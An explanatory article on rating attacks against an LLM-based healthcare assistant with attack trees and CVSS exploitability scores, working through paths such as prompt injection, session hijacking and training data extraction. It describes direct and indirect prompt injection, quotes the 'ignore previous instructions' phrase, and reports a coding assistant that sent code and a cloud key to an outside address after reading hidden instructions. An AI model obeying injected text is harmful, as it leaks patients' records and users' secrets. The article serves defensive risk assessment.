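# Scoring attack paths in AI systems with attack trees and CVSS exploitability, and what the scores mean

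## What are attack trees and CVSS exploitability scores?

An attack tree is a diagram of the ways someone could reach a hostile goal, such as reading a stranger's medical record. The goal is the root, and the steps that lead to it branch out below. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a standard for rating software flaws from 0 to 10. Its exploitability sub-score rates how easily an attacker can use a flaw. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) combines attack trees and CVSS to rate attacks on systems built around a large language model (LLM), a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply to a prompt. The paper's test case is a healthcare assistant that answers questions from patients and clinicians and can look up health records.

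### Attack trees

*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the idea with a physical safe. A thief can open the safe by picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting it open, or arranging beforehand for a faulty installation. Opening the safe is an OR node because any one of these is enough. Learning the combination is also an OR node, since the thief can either find it written down or get it from the owner. One way to get it from the owner is to eavesdrop, which is an AND node because the thief must listen in and the owner must say the combination aloud. A step that the tree does not break down further is a leaf.

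The analyst gives each leaf a value and works upwards. If the values are "possible" and "impossible", an OR node is possible when any child is, and an AND node only when all children are. If the values are costs, an OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. In Schneier's invented figures, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the owner pays that person more, so that the bribe rises to $80,000, the cost of the goal rises only to $60,000, because the thief can use threats instead at that price. A countermeasure against the cheapest attack raises the cost of the goal by no more than the difference between that attack and the next cheapest, which the analyst can read from the tree.

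Schneier advises building a tree by listing the attack goals, thinking of every attack against each goal, asking someone else to add to the result, and repeating this process, possibly for months. He concedes that you can always miss an attack. The value calculated at the root therefore accounts only for the attacks that somebody thought of.

Mauw and Oostdijk's *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005) gave attack trees a precise meaning. A tree represents a collection of attacks, and each attack is the bundle of leaves that the attacker must carry out. In their example, the attacker wants a free lunch. One attack, "Eat-n-run", consists of ordering a meal and leaving without paying, and the whole tree represents six such bundles. Two trees that look different are equivalent if they yield the same bundles. Mauw and Oostdijk also note that the analyst needs judgement to find good values for the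 leaves, while the kind of quantity, such as cost or required skill, usually determines how to combine them.

Their definition leaves out order in time. Order is essential to many computer attacks, so several authors added a third kind of node, the sequential AND or SAND. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defines a SAND as a node whose goal the attacker reaches only by reaching all the subgoals in a precise order. In its example, an attacker wants full administrative control of a file server. On one route, the attacker exploits the file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted machines, uses that trust to run commands remotely, and then triggers a memory error on the server to gain full control. Each step depends on the one before it, so this route is a SAND. The other route needs two separate memory errors in the login software,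 which the attacker can exploit in either order, so it is a plain AND. An OR node at the root joins the two routes.

None of these trees includes the defender's actions. In *Attack–defense trees*, Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2014) added defence nodes, which can appear at any level and which further attacks can counter. In their data centre example, attackers guess passwords with a dictionary attack. The centre responds by requiring strong passwords, but staff then write these on sticky notes, which gives attackers another way to get in. Nagaraja and Bahsi use a simpler form of attack-defence tree, in which a defence node represents a family of controls attached to one step and makes that step harder without removing it.

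### A system built around a language model

Nagaraja and Bahsi analyse an assistant with a five-part design that many similar systems share. A web application handles users' sessions. The orchestrator is a software layer behind it that plans the steps, calls tools and passes intermediate results along. The tools and outside resources include translators and clinical knowledge bases. A record store, here a hospital's electronic health record platform, supplies patient data. The language model receives the material the orchestrator has assembled and returns an answer.

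This design has a weakness that ordinary software lacks. The user's question, the record and the page from the knowledge base all reach the model as text, and language models do not separate instructions from other data, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection tags along as GenAI enters daily government use*, a news report on a paper by the Center for Internet Security. An attacker who gets a sentence into that text may be able to steer the system. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it comes in two forms:

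- In direct prompt injection the attacker enters the hostile instructions, for instance by telling the assistant to disregard its rules and print another patient's record. The instructions may be in plain words, in a parameter of a web request, or in an encoding that a filter fails to recognise.
- In indirect prompt injection the attacker hides the instructions in content that the system later reads, such as a web page, an email or an entry in a knowledge base. The attacker need never open the assistant at all.

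Indirect injection has worked in demonstrations. In one that Help Net Security describes, a coding assistant processed instructions hidden in a page of documentation and sent pieces of code and a cloud access key to an outside address.

The small attack tree below shows ways to read a private record in this system. It extends a toy example from Nagaraja and Bahsi, which has only branches 1a and 1b before the injection.

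```
GOAL: read another patient's record through the assistant
      [SAND: 1, then 2]

 1. Get hostile text into the model's prompt   [OR]
    1a. Log in as an ordinary user and type it
    1b. Intercept a real user's message and alter it
        (defence: encrypted connections)
    1c. Plant it in a page the assistant consults   [AND]
        - gain write access to the page
        - hide the text so that human readers miss it

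 2. Get the model to act on the text and return the record
    (defence: filters on prompts)
```

The tree has five leaves and three attacks, in Mauw and Oostdijk's sense of the word. Each attack is one of the branches 1a, 1b or 1c followed by step 2. Nagaraja and Bahsi model every attack path as a precondition (P) followed by an execution step (V). In this tree, the precondition is the foothold in step 1, and the execution step is step 2, the attack that the foothold makes possible.

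### CVE records and the CVSS formula

The leaves of an attack tree must be given values, and many public ratings already exist for software flaws. Each published vulnerability has an identifier in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue, made up of a year and a number, such as CVE-2017-5638. Most CVE records come with a CVSS rating. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation for incident-response teams, owns the CVSS standard. Its *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 3.1* has three groups of metrics: Base metrics for the lasting properties of a flaw, Temporal metrics for things that change, such as the availability of attack code, and Environmental metrics for the circumstances of one organisation. Publishers usually give only the Base metrics.

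Four of the Base metrics concern exploitability. The analyst picks one value for each, and each value has a fixed weight.

| Metric | Value | Meaning | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network (N) | The attacker can work from across a network, up to the whole internet | 0.85 |
| | Adjacent (A) | The attacker must be on the same local network or within a similarly limited zone | 0.62 |
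| | Local (L) | The attacker works on the machine itself, or gets a user to open a malicious file | 0.55 |
| | Physical (P) | The attacker must touch the device | 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low (L) | The attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly | 0.77 |
| | High (H) | Success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None (N) | The attacker needs no account | 0.85 |
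| | Low (L) | The attacker needs the rights of a basic user | 0.62 |
| | High (H) | The attacker needs administrative or similar rights | 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None (N) | Nobody else has to do anything | 0.85 |
| | Required (R) | Another person must take some action first | 0.62 |

The weights for privileges hold when a further metric, Scope, has the value Unchanged. The exploitability sub-score, E, is the product of the four weights and a constant:

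E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

Analysts write the chosen values as a vector. For AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N, a flaw that anyone on the internet can exploit at will, without an account and without help from a user, the calculation is:

E = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887, or about 3.89

This vector has the highest possible exploitability score at this Scope, 3.89, because all four metrics have the value that suits the attacker best. The lowest possible score is 0.12, for an attack that needs physical contact, difficult conditions, high privileges and a user's help. An exploitability score of 3 is therefore near the top of its range, although it would look low on a ten-point scale. Changing only the attack complexity to High lowers the score from 3.89 to 2.22. FIRST's examples of High complexity include an attacker who has to get into the network path between a user and a service, as in branch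 1b of the tree.

The base score adds the damage. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) as None (0), Low (0.22) or High (0.56). At Scope Unchanged, the formulas are:

ISS = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)

Impact = 6.42 × ISS

Base score = Roundup(the smaller of Impact + E and 10)

ISS stands for impact sub-score. If the impact is zero, the base score is also zero. Roundup rounds a number up to one decimal place, so 4.02 becomes 4.1 in the example from NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations*.

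CVE-2017-5638 is an example of how the formulas work. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) lists its official vector. The four exploitability values are the ones in the calculation above, Scope is Unchanged, and the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High. ISS is therefore 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915 and Impact is 5.87. Adding the exploitability score of 3.89 gives 9.76, which rounds up to a base score of 9.8. FIRST labels scores of 9.0 and above Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 4.0 to 6.9 Medium. A flaw that is just as easy to exploit, but exposes private records and does no other harm, has an Impact of 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60. Adding 3.89 gives 7.48, which rounds up to 7.5, or High. A reader could not tell from the base scores alone that the two flaws are equally easy to exploit.

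CVSS weights reflect an agreed order of severity among vulnerabilities. They were not derived from counts of how often attacks succeed, so a weight of 0.85 for a network attack does not mean an 85% chance of success. According to FIRST, a working group assigned metric values and severity levels to real vulnerabilities. The group and the firm Deloitte & Touche then adjusted the formula's parameters until its results fell within the intended severity level or no more than half a point outside it.

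Scope depends on security authorities, FIRST's term for mechanisms that control who may access what, such as applications, operating systems and sandboxes. Scope is Unchanged if a flaw affects only resources under the same authority, and Changed if the harm reaches resources under another. A database that serves a single application counts as part of that application.

Nagaraja and Bahsi keep Scope at Unchanged throughout because they define all the attacker's goals within the assistant's own security domain. This keeps the calculations simple and comparable, but it is questionable for a hospital whose record platform also serves other software. Under FIRST's definition, a leak from such a platform through the assistant could well count as a change of scope, which would raise the base score in the example above from 7.5 to 8.6. The exploitability score would stay at 3.89, because Scope affects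 it only when the attack requires Low or High privileges.

FIRST released CVSS version 4.0 in 2023. Nagaraja and Bahsi use version 3.1 because most of the published vulnerabilities whose ratings they borrow still have vectors in that version.

### One flaw, several steps

A CVSS vector describes a single flaw, starting from the point when the attacker is ready to exploit it. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker has already found the flaw and, if the attack works only under a specific configuration, that the configuration is in place. The Privileges Required metric covers the rights an attacker must already have, but at a fixed weight. A basic user account counts as 0.62 whether anyone can sign up for one or the attacker must first trick a nurse into revealing her password.

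A score for a single flaw may leave out little when the flaw is in one exposed server, but an attack on an assistant usually involves more steps. On branch 1c, the attacker has to gain write access to a page and hide the text there, and then a user's question has to lead the orchestrator to that page before the model can act on the text. A score for the injection alone would leave out most of these steps and the points where a defender could have stopped the attack. An attack tree shows the steps and their order but has no common scale for scoring the leaves. Nagaraja and Bahsi therefore give each leaf a CVSS exploitability sub-score, combine these into one value for the whole path, and add impact only at the goal.

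## How does a tree of attack steps become one score?

Nagaraja and Bahsi designed their procedure for early development, when a team has a plan of the system but nothing deployed to scan for flaws, so they start from a list of threats. In earlier work on the same healthcare assistant, they divided the system into eight trust zones, including the user, the orchestrator and the record platform, and treated every data flow between zones as a possible attack route. In a companion study, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), they arranged these threats into attack trees and rated the likelihood and impact of the resulting risks by judgement, each from 1 to 5. Misdiagnosis of a critical illness received a 4 for likelihood, because a prompt injection requires no medical knowledge or special access, and a 5 for impact. Multiplying the two gives a risk score of 20.

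*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* reuses the trees but replaces the likelihood ratings with CVSS exploitability scores. According to the paper, improvised likelihood scales are easier to apply, but they have no standard scoring and rarely refer to particular published vulnerabilities. Analysts who use them cannot easily draw on existing data or compare their results with the ratings security teams already use.

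The paper demonstrates a method on one modelled healthcare assistant. Nagaraja and Bahsi did not attack a live system, and they report no outside expert review of the scores, which the companion study had listed as future work. Every score comes from ratings of flaws in other software, the authors' estimates where no rating fitted, and rules for combining these values. The initial scores describe the assistant before any defences are added.

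### The procedure

1. Choose the attacker's goal and draw a tree for it. Nagaraja and Bahsi use three goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking health records, and cutting off access to records.
2. Split each attack path into a precondition (P) and an execution step (V), with a SAND node above them. P is usually a family of alternative footholds under an OR node.
3. For each leaf, find a representative CVE, which is a published vulnerability that resembles the step. Copy the four exploitability values from its vector and compute E.
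4. Combine the scores within P and within V. An OR node takes the highest score among its children, and an AND node takes the lowest.
5. Count how many preconditions have Low attack complexity and how many have High. Give V the complexity that most of them have, or High if there is a tie, and compute its score again. The authors write V* for the execution step after this change.
6. Take the lower of the scores for P and V* as the path score.
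7. At the goal, rate the losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability, compute Impact, add the path score and round up. The result is the base score.

For a path with alternative preconditions, the calculation of the path score is:

E(P) = the highest E among the preconditions

E(V*) = 8.22 × AV × AC(majority) × PR × UI, with AV, PR and UI from V's own vector

E(path) = the smaller of E(P) and E(V*)

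If V has several variants, each gets the majority complexity, and an OR node above them takes the highest result. A goal with several paths is also an OR node, so its score would be that of the easiest path, but Nagaraja and Bahsi report each path separately.

### Why the authors chose these rules

The method starts from goals because the same threat can lead to different harms. A stolen session, for example, may lead to a wrong prescription or a leaked record, depending on the rest of the path. P comes before V because an attempt to exploit the system matters only once the attacker has the necessary foothold. The split also separates controls that make the model harder to reach, such as a stronger login, from those that make it harder to attack once reached, such as a prompt filter.

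An early design has no vulnerability records of its own, so the analyst borrows the CVSS vector of a representative CVE for each step in the tree. The CVE must involve the same technique as the step and have a public CVSS v3.1 vector. The attacker's position, the privileges required and the need for a user's help must also be comparable. If several CVEs qualify, the analyst lists them and uses the highest exploitability score as a worst case. If none does, the analyst adapts the vector of a similar vulnerability and records the reasoning. The calculation cannot establish how well a flaw in one product represents an attack step against another.

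Some conditions do not fit into a CVSS vector. An attacker can extract patient data from a model's training material only if the model has memorised it, and none of the four exploitability metrics covers memorisation. Nagaraja and Bahsi assume in their scenario that the model has memorised the data, and score the remaining steps.

An OR node takes the maximum of its children's scores because the attacker is assumed to pick the easiest option. An AND node takes the minimum because the attacker has to complete every child, and the hardest one is used as the measure of the whole. The SAND node between P and V takes the minimum for the same reason. Difficulty does not accumulate under this rule, whereas the costs in Schneier's trees add up at an AND node.

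Nagaraja and Bahsi base the majority complexity rule on the reasoning that the way an attacker gets in affects how hard the next step will be. Ordinary phishing or a simple misconfiguration can give the attacker a stable foothold from which to try repeatedly. A foothold that depends on rare timing, or on precise manipulation of a cache (a store of recent results), is more fragile. Attack complexity is the CVSS metric for such conditions, so Nagaraja and Bahsi carry over only that metric from the preconditions to V.

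The other three metrics keep their values from V's own representative CVE, because they describe the interface that the attacker faces at that point. If the analyst carried them over too, the same login or the same click by a user would count twice, once in P and once in V. The calculation does not use the complexity value in V's own CVE record. The authors describe the treatment of ties as conservative, although High complexity lowers the score, which is the less cautious direction for a defender.

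Analysts score impact only at the goal because impact depends on the goal, while the difficulty of a step does not. Stealing a session is equally hard whether the attacker wants to alter a prescription or read a record, so an analyst can score that step once and use the result in both trees. Scoring impact at every step would also count the same damage several times along one path.

For each goal, Nagaraja and Bahsi set one kind of loss to High and the other two to None. They set integrity to High for interference with medical procedures, confidentiality for leaked records, and availability for lost access. Impact is therefore always 3.60. Since exploitability cannot exceed 3.89 at this Scope, no path in the paper can have a base score above 7.5.

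Scope stays Unchanged because the analysis excludes attacks that spread from the assistant to other systems. Fixing Scope also means that two leaves requiring the same privileges get the same privileges weight, even if the publisher of one borrowed CVE rated its Scope as Changed. In FIRST's specification, Low privileges have a weight of 0.62 when Scope is Unchanged and 0.68 when it is Changed.

### The prompt-injection path in full

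Nagaraja and Bahsi work through one path step by step. In it, the attacker uses prompt injection to try to interfere with medical procedures, for example by making the assistant recommend the wrong treatment.

The attacker first needs some control over what reaches the model. The tree contains five ways to get it, and any one is enough. The attacker can steal a user's login or session, or infect a user's computer with malware that alters prompts before they leave it. An authorised user can also turn hostile. An attacker with a stolen API key (a secret code that lets a program call a service directly) can send prompts to the system behind the web page. Finally, in a man-in-the-middle attack, the attacker intercepts the web session and changes the messages on their way.

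| Precondition | Representative CVE | Exploitability vector | E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account or session | CVE-2025-22222 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N | 2.84 |
| Hijacked user computer | CVE-2025-22457, CVE-2025-53770, CVE-2025-32433 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N | 3.89 |
| Malicious authorised user | CVE-2025-42957 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N | 2.84 |
| Stolen API key | CVE-2024-12012 | AV:N/AC:L/PR:L/UI:R | 2.07 |
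| Man-in-the-middle attack | CVE-2024-50691 | AV:N/AC:H/PR:N/UI:N | 2.22 |

FIRST's weights reproduce all five scores. The hijacked computer has the vector with the maximum score of 3.89, and the man-in-the-middle attack differs from it only in its High complexity, which lowers the score to 2.22. The calculations for the other two vectors are:

- Account or malicious user: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835, or 2.84
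- API key: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.62 = 2.068, or 2.07

The five preconditions are alternatives, so P takes the highest score:

E(P) = max(2.84, 3.89, 2.84, 2.07, 2.22) = 3.89

Four preconditions have Low complexity and one has High. The majority is Low, and V receives that value.

For the execution step, the attacker can inject the hostile instructions directly or indirectly. In the full tree, direct injection includes plain, parameter-based and encoded instructions, as well as text that the attacker has optimised against the model. Indirect injection can reach the model through a translator, a knowledge base or a compromised tool. The calculation omits these subtypes and uses one CVE for all direct injection, CVE-2024-5184, and one for all indirect injection, CVE-2025-46059.

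Both variants have the values AV:N, PR:N and UI:N. With Low complexity from the preconditions, each has the maximum score of 3.89. The OR node above them takes the higher of two equal numbers:

E(V*) = max(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89

The path score follows from the SAND node:

E(path) = min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89

At the goal, the authors rate the loss of integrity as High, because the attacker corrupts clinical guidance, and the other two losses as None:

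ISS = 1 − (1 − 0) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

Impact = 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60

Base score = Roundup(3.60 + 3.89) = Roundup(7.48) = 7.5, or High

The sum is 7.48 rather than 7.49 because the calculation keeps the unrounded values until the end.

The hijacked computer alone determines E(P). If the API key scored 0.5 instead of 2.07, the path score would still be 3.89. Without the hijacked computer, E(P) and the path score would both fall to 2.84, and the base score would be 6.5. The other preconditions still affect the result through their complexity. If two of the four Low preconditions became High, the majority would be High, three to two. The injection would then score 2.22 and the path's base score would be 5.9, even if the hijacked computer kept its score of 3.89.

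An analyst can reuse this path for the theft of health records without rescoring any leaf. The goal's ratings become High for confidentiality and None for integrity and availability. Impact remains 3.60 and the base score 7.5.

### A path with a harder execution step

Both halves of the path have the same score in the prompt-injection calculation, so taking the minimum doesn't change the result. The minimum does matter for prompt flooding, where the attacker sends so many prompts, or such demanding ones, that legitimate users can no longer get an answer.

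This path has five alternative preconditions: no limit on query rate (2.84), poor session management (1.62), poor authentication (3.89), no input checks (2.84), and interfaces that accept unlimited traffic (3.89). E(P) is therefore 3.89, the highest of these scores. Only poor session management has High complexity, so the majority complexity is Low.

The flooding itself scores 2.84. Its representative CVE, CVE-2025-46569, had no official v3.1 vector when the authors wrote, and they derived one themselves. The remaining steps are short:

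E(path) = min(3.89, 2.84) = 2.84

Base score = Roundup(3.60 + 2.84) = Roundup(6.43) = 6.5, or Medium

The easiest leaf in the tree scores 3.89, but the attacker still has to carry out the flooding after gaining that foothold. Taking the maximum at the SAND node would have given a path score of 3.89 and a base score of 7.5.

FIRST's *User Guide* (2019) treats a sequence of vulnerabilities differently. It lets an analyst combine the least restrictive exploitability metrics in the chain with the most severe impact metrics. In its example, vulnerability B lets a remote attacker without an account run code on a machine if a local user takes some action, but does only limited damage. Vulnerability A requires a basic account on the machine itself, but causes High losses of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The chain from B to A is scored with the exploitability of B (2.84) and the impact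 of A (5.87), which gives a base score of 8.8.

In Nagaraja and Bahsi's procedure, B would be the precondition and A the execution step. B has Low complexity, so A keeps its own Low complexity and its exploitability score of 1.83. The path score is min(2.84, 1.83) = 1.83, and with A's impact the base score is 7.8, one point lower than FIRST's. The scores differ because A's vector includes requirements for local access and a user account, which lower its exploitability score. FIRST disregards these requirements in the chain because an attacker who has exploited B already has both. The prompt-injection path doesn't have this problem because the vectors for its execution step require neither local access nor an account.

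### Ties and a small data-access tree

Nagaraja and Bahsi illustrate the majority rule with a made-up path that has two preconditions. One scores 2.8 with Low complexity and the other 1.6 with High. One Low and one High is a tie, so V receives High complexity only because of the rule for ties, although they call the majority "tie-free". They then assume a score of 2.1 for V*, so the path score is min(2.8, 2.1) = 2.1. The paper's final score is a misprint. With a confidentiality impact of 3.60, the correct base score is Roundup(5.70) = 5.7.

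The assumed 2.1 is also not a score that V* could have. With High complexity, the highest possible exploitability score is 2.22 and the next highest is 1.62. The small tree for reading another patient's record makes a better example, because real vectors are available for its steps. Nagaraja and Bahsi give no scores for their two-branch version of it, but the vectors from their prompt-injection calculation supply them:

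```
GOAL: read another patient's record      base score 5.9
      [SAND: P, then V]                  min(2.84, 2.22) = 2.22

 P. Get hostile text into the prompt     max(2.84, 2.22) = 2.84
    [OR]
    - log in as an ordinary user         2.84, complexity Low
    - intercept and alter a message      2.22, complexity High

 V. Inject the instructions              3.89 with complexity Low
    (the tie makes complexity High)      2.22 with complexity High
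```

The easiest way in is to log in as an ordinary user, so E(P) is 2.84. The injection has one Low and one High precondition, so the tie rule gives it High complexity. This lowers its score from 3.89 to 2.22, which is also the path score. Adding the confidentiality impact of 3.60 gives 5.82, which rounds up to 5.9, a Medium score.

The injection step has the same vector here as in the larger tree, where the path to a patient's record had a base score of 7.5. The lower result comes entirely from the shorter list of preconditions. That list no longer includes the hijacked computer, which had the highest score. The difficult interception now accounts for half of the complexity count, even though an attacker who can log in doesn't need to intercept anything.

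## Do the scores tell different attacks apart?

### The data-access tree

The three branches of Nagaraja and Bahsi's attack tree for leaking health records all have a base score of 7.5, though the attacks on different branches have little in common.

In a **user session compromise**, the attacker either intercepts the traffic between a user and the web application and reads the prompts and answers, or uses prompt injection to make the model reveal earlier context or patient details.

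**Model session compromise.** The orchestrator keeps a short-term memory of each conversation for follow-up questions. An attacker who takes over an active session can retrieve health data from that memory. In session fixation, the attacker gets the system to accept a session identifier the attacker already knows, and gains access once the victim uses it. The branch also covers two cache attacks. If all users share a store of recent answers and the software doesn't check whose answer it returns, one patient may receive another's. Language models also keep intermediate results in a key-value cache to respond faster. If several users share that cache, an attacker can recover pieces of other users' text by sending probing inputs.

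A model trained on patient records may have memorised some of them, and an attacker can write prompts that make it reproduce the text (training data extraction). An attacker can also infer a patient's likely condition from the model's answers (model inversion) or determine whether a patient's record was in the training data (membership inference).

```
GOAL: leak health records   [OR]        base score 7.5 on each branch

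 User session compromise   [OR]         max(2.22, 3.89) = 3.89
   - intercept the web session          2.22
   - inject a prompt                    3.89

 Model session compromise   [SAND]      min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89
   P  weak authentication               3.89
      no isolation between sessions     1.62
      (also: memory not cleared)
   V  session hijacking or fixation     3.89
      (also: cache attacks)

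 Training data extraction   [SAND]      min(3.89, 3.89) = 3.89
   P  open query interface              3.89
      no rate limit                     2.84
      weak output filter                2.07
   V  extract or infer records          3.89
   Assumed: the model has memorised records
```

On every branch, the easiest option has the highest possible exploitability score, and the OR nodes discard the harder options. Adding 3.60 to that score for a High loss of confidentiality gives 7.5 after rounding.

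Training data extraction scores 7.5 on the assumption that the model has memorised records, regardless of how much it has memorised. The score is the same for a model that can reproduce whole clinical notes and one that has retained a few phrases. Membership inference also scores 7.5, although it reveals one fact about a patient rather than the record itself. If an analyst rated that loss of confidentiality as Low, the base score would be 5.3.

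### Fifteen branches, three scores

The same thing happens across all three of the paper's trees:

| Goal | Branch | Path score | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interfere with medical procedures | Prompt injection | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Model session mismanagement | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Orchestration errors, such as injected tasks | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Model tampering, such as poisoned training data | 3.89 | 7.5 |
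| | Interception of the web session | 2.22 | 5.9 |
| Leak health records | User session compromise | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Model session compromise | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Training data extraction | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| Cut off access to records | Prompt flooding | 2.84 | 6.5 |
| | Orchestrator abuse, such as endless loops between tools | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Exhaustion of memory or computing power | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Attacks on outside tools | 3.89 | 7.5 |
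| | Prompt injection | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Model tampering | 3.89 | 7.5 |
| | Access control abuse | 3.89 | 7.5 |

Thirteen of the 15 branches score 7.5, one scores 6.5 and one 5.9. The scores differ in only 27 of the 105 possible pairs of branches, and each of those 27 pairs includes web interception, prompt flooding or both. Prompt flooding differs from the 13 only because of a vector that the authors derived themselves, and changing one metric value would raise its score to 7.5.

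Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge a "striking concentration" of scores around 7.5 and attribute it to their modelling choices. They selected attacks that work across a network, usually with low complexity and without privileges or help from a user. They also cite the single High impact at each goal, the serious scenarios they chose and the absence of defences.

They add that CVSS's fixed weights and rounding make many combinations of metric values converge near 7.5. But with an Impact of 3.60, only an exploitability score of 3.89 produces a base score of 7.5, and only one vector has that exploitability score. The 13 branches were therefore identical before rounding, so rounding didn't cause their scores to match.

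Reusing leaves also contributes to the equal scores. Prompt injection appears in all three trees. CVE-2025-46801, which represents weak authentication, is among the preconditions of ten branches: both model session branches, orchestration errors, and all seven ways of cutting off access. Its score of 3.89 is enough to give the precondition half of all ten branches the maximum. The 13 equal scores therefore amount to far fewer than 13 independent findings that the attacks are equally easy.

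### How many scores are possible?

The four exploitability metrics have four, two, three and two possible values, which makes 48 vectors. At Scope Unchanged these produce only 34 different scores, because the weights 0.85 and 0.62 recur in several metrics. An attack that needs a basic account, for example, has the same score as one that needs a user's click.

Twelve of the 48 vectors describe network attacks, and they produce ten different exploitability scores. The table lists each one with the base score it gives when combined with the paper's Impact of 3.60.

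| What the attacker needs | Low complexity | High complexity |
|---|---|---|
| No account and no user action | 3.89 → 7.5 | 2.22 → 5.9 |
| A basic account or a user's action | 2.84 → 6.5 | 1.62 → 5.3 |
| A basic account and a user's action | 2.07 → 5.7 | 1.18 → 4.8 |
| High privileges | 1.23 → 4.9 | 0.71 → 4.4 |
| High privileges and a user's action | 0.90 → 4.5 | 0.51 → 4.2 |

The paper's branches use three of these ten scores. The highest possible score is 3.89 and the next highest is 2.84, so any path without the top score is more than a point below it.

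Combining steps in a tree doesn't create finer grades. A maximum or minimum is always one of its inputs, and the majority complexity rule can change an execution step's score only to another of the 34 possible scores. A path with 20 steps therefore has the same possible scores as a single flaw. Adding alternatives under an OR node can raise its score but never lower it, so a more thorough list of footholds tends to raise E(P) towards the maximum.

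### An earlier test on 56 attacks

Mansour Bahar and Wazan had already questioned whether CVSS can tell different attacks on language models apart. They collected 56 attacks from the research literature, eight for each of seven types, including jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), prompt injection, model extraction and poisoning. They scored every attack with four systems: CVSS, DREAD (five ratings out of 10), the OWASP Risk Rating (likelihood times impact), and SSVC, a decision tree that assigns a priority from "Defer" to "Immediate".

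Three language-model systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, did the rating. The researchers reviewed the models' reasoning, questioned answers that looked mistaken, and combined the three ratings factor by factor.

CVSS metrics have categories rather than numbers as values, so Mansour Bahar and Wazan measured their variation by entropy:

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of attacks with a given value. If all eight attacks of a type have the same value, H is 0. An even split between two values gives 1, and a seven-to-one split gives 0.54. Attack vector hardly varied, since 55 of the 56 attacks were rated Network. Privileges required and user interaction were None for most types. Only attack complexity varied appreciably. The researchers concluded that the existing systems do not adequately distinguish these attacks.

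Their base scores for prompt injection are less uniform than that conclusion suggests:

| Prompt-injection attack | GPT-4o | Llama | Perplexity | Combined vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ignore previous instructions" | 7.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Indirect injection through a file | 5.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| General injection framework | 7.5 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 8.2 |
| Instructions hidden in images or sounds | 6.1 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
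| Automated universal injection | 6.1 | 10.0 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
| Backdoor that a trigger activates | 8.2 | 8.0 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Tampering with the chat history | 5.9 | 7.4 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Deceiving a model that judges answers | 5.9 | 8.7 | 5.9 | 6.5 |

The eight attacks have six different combined scores, ranging from 5.9 to 9.3. Some of this variation comes from confidentiality and Scope, which Nagaraja and Bahsi keep constant within each goal. But exploitability varies too. Calculated from the combined vectors, it is 3.89 for three attacks, 2.22 for one and 1.62 for four.

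### The metrics or the raters?

The scores may vary little because CVSS has too few categories for these attacks, or because the models gave stock answers. The individual ratings show clear signs of stock answers. Perplexity gave all eight prompt injections the same vector except for attack complexity, and Llama rated the losses of confidentiality and integrity as High every time. Mansour Bahar and Wazan also noticed that GPT-4o gave two jailbreaks identical OWASP ratings until they asked it for distinct ones. Some of the variation may therefore come from the prompting.

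The scores also differed widely between models. For the automated universal injection, they were 6.1, 10.0 and 7.5, a range of 3.9 points, while the combined scores for all eight attacks span only 3.4 points. The combined score for this attack is 9.3, well above the three models' average of 7.9, because the researchers combined the metrics before calculating the score.

As a check on the method, the models also rated nine published CVEs, and the combined CVSS vector matched the official one for seven. The official vectors had been public for years and the models could have seen them in training, so the matches are weaker evidence for the method than they appear.

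Yet better raters wouldn't make every metric vary. An attacker normally reaches an online model over a network, so a human expert would presumably also rate the attack vector as Network. Ratings of ordinary software flaws are skewed too. In *From Description to Score* (2025), which tested language models as CVSS raters, 83% of the vulnerabilities had Low attack complexity. The best model on that metric, GPT-5, improved on the baseline by less than 1%. So language models may rate attack complexity poorly, and it was the only metric that separated Mansour Bahar and Wazan's attacks.

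CVSS can produce more varied scores for attacks on language-model systems. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to such systems, rated the exploitability of five of its attacks at 1.6, 1.6, 2.2, 0.2 and 2.8. The lowest score belongs to an attack that requires physical access and high privileges. The spread of scores depends as much on which attacks are chosen as on who rates them, and a set made up almost entirely of network attacks will get similar scores from any careful rater.

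Scores that vary more between attacks can also mislead. *SkillVetBench* (2026) examined add-on skills for AI agents and reported mean CVSS 4.0 scores from 1.84 for data exposure to 4.54 for memory poisoning. A hospital that ranked its risks by these averages would put leaked records last. The paper argues that the low score for data exposure is misleading because CVSS cannot model instructions that make an agent send data out.

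### Do attack paths restore the differences?

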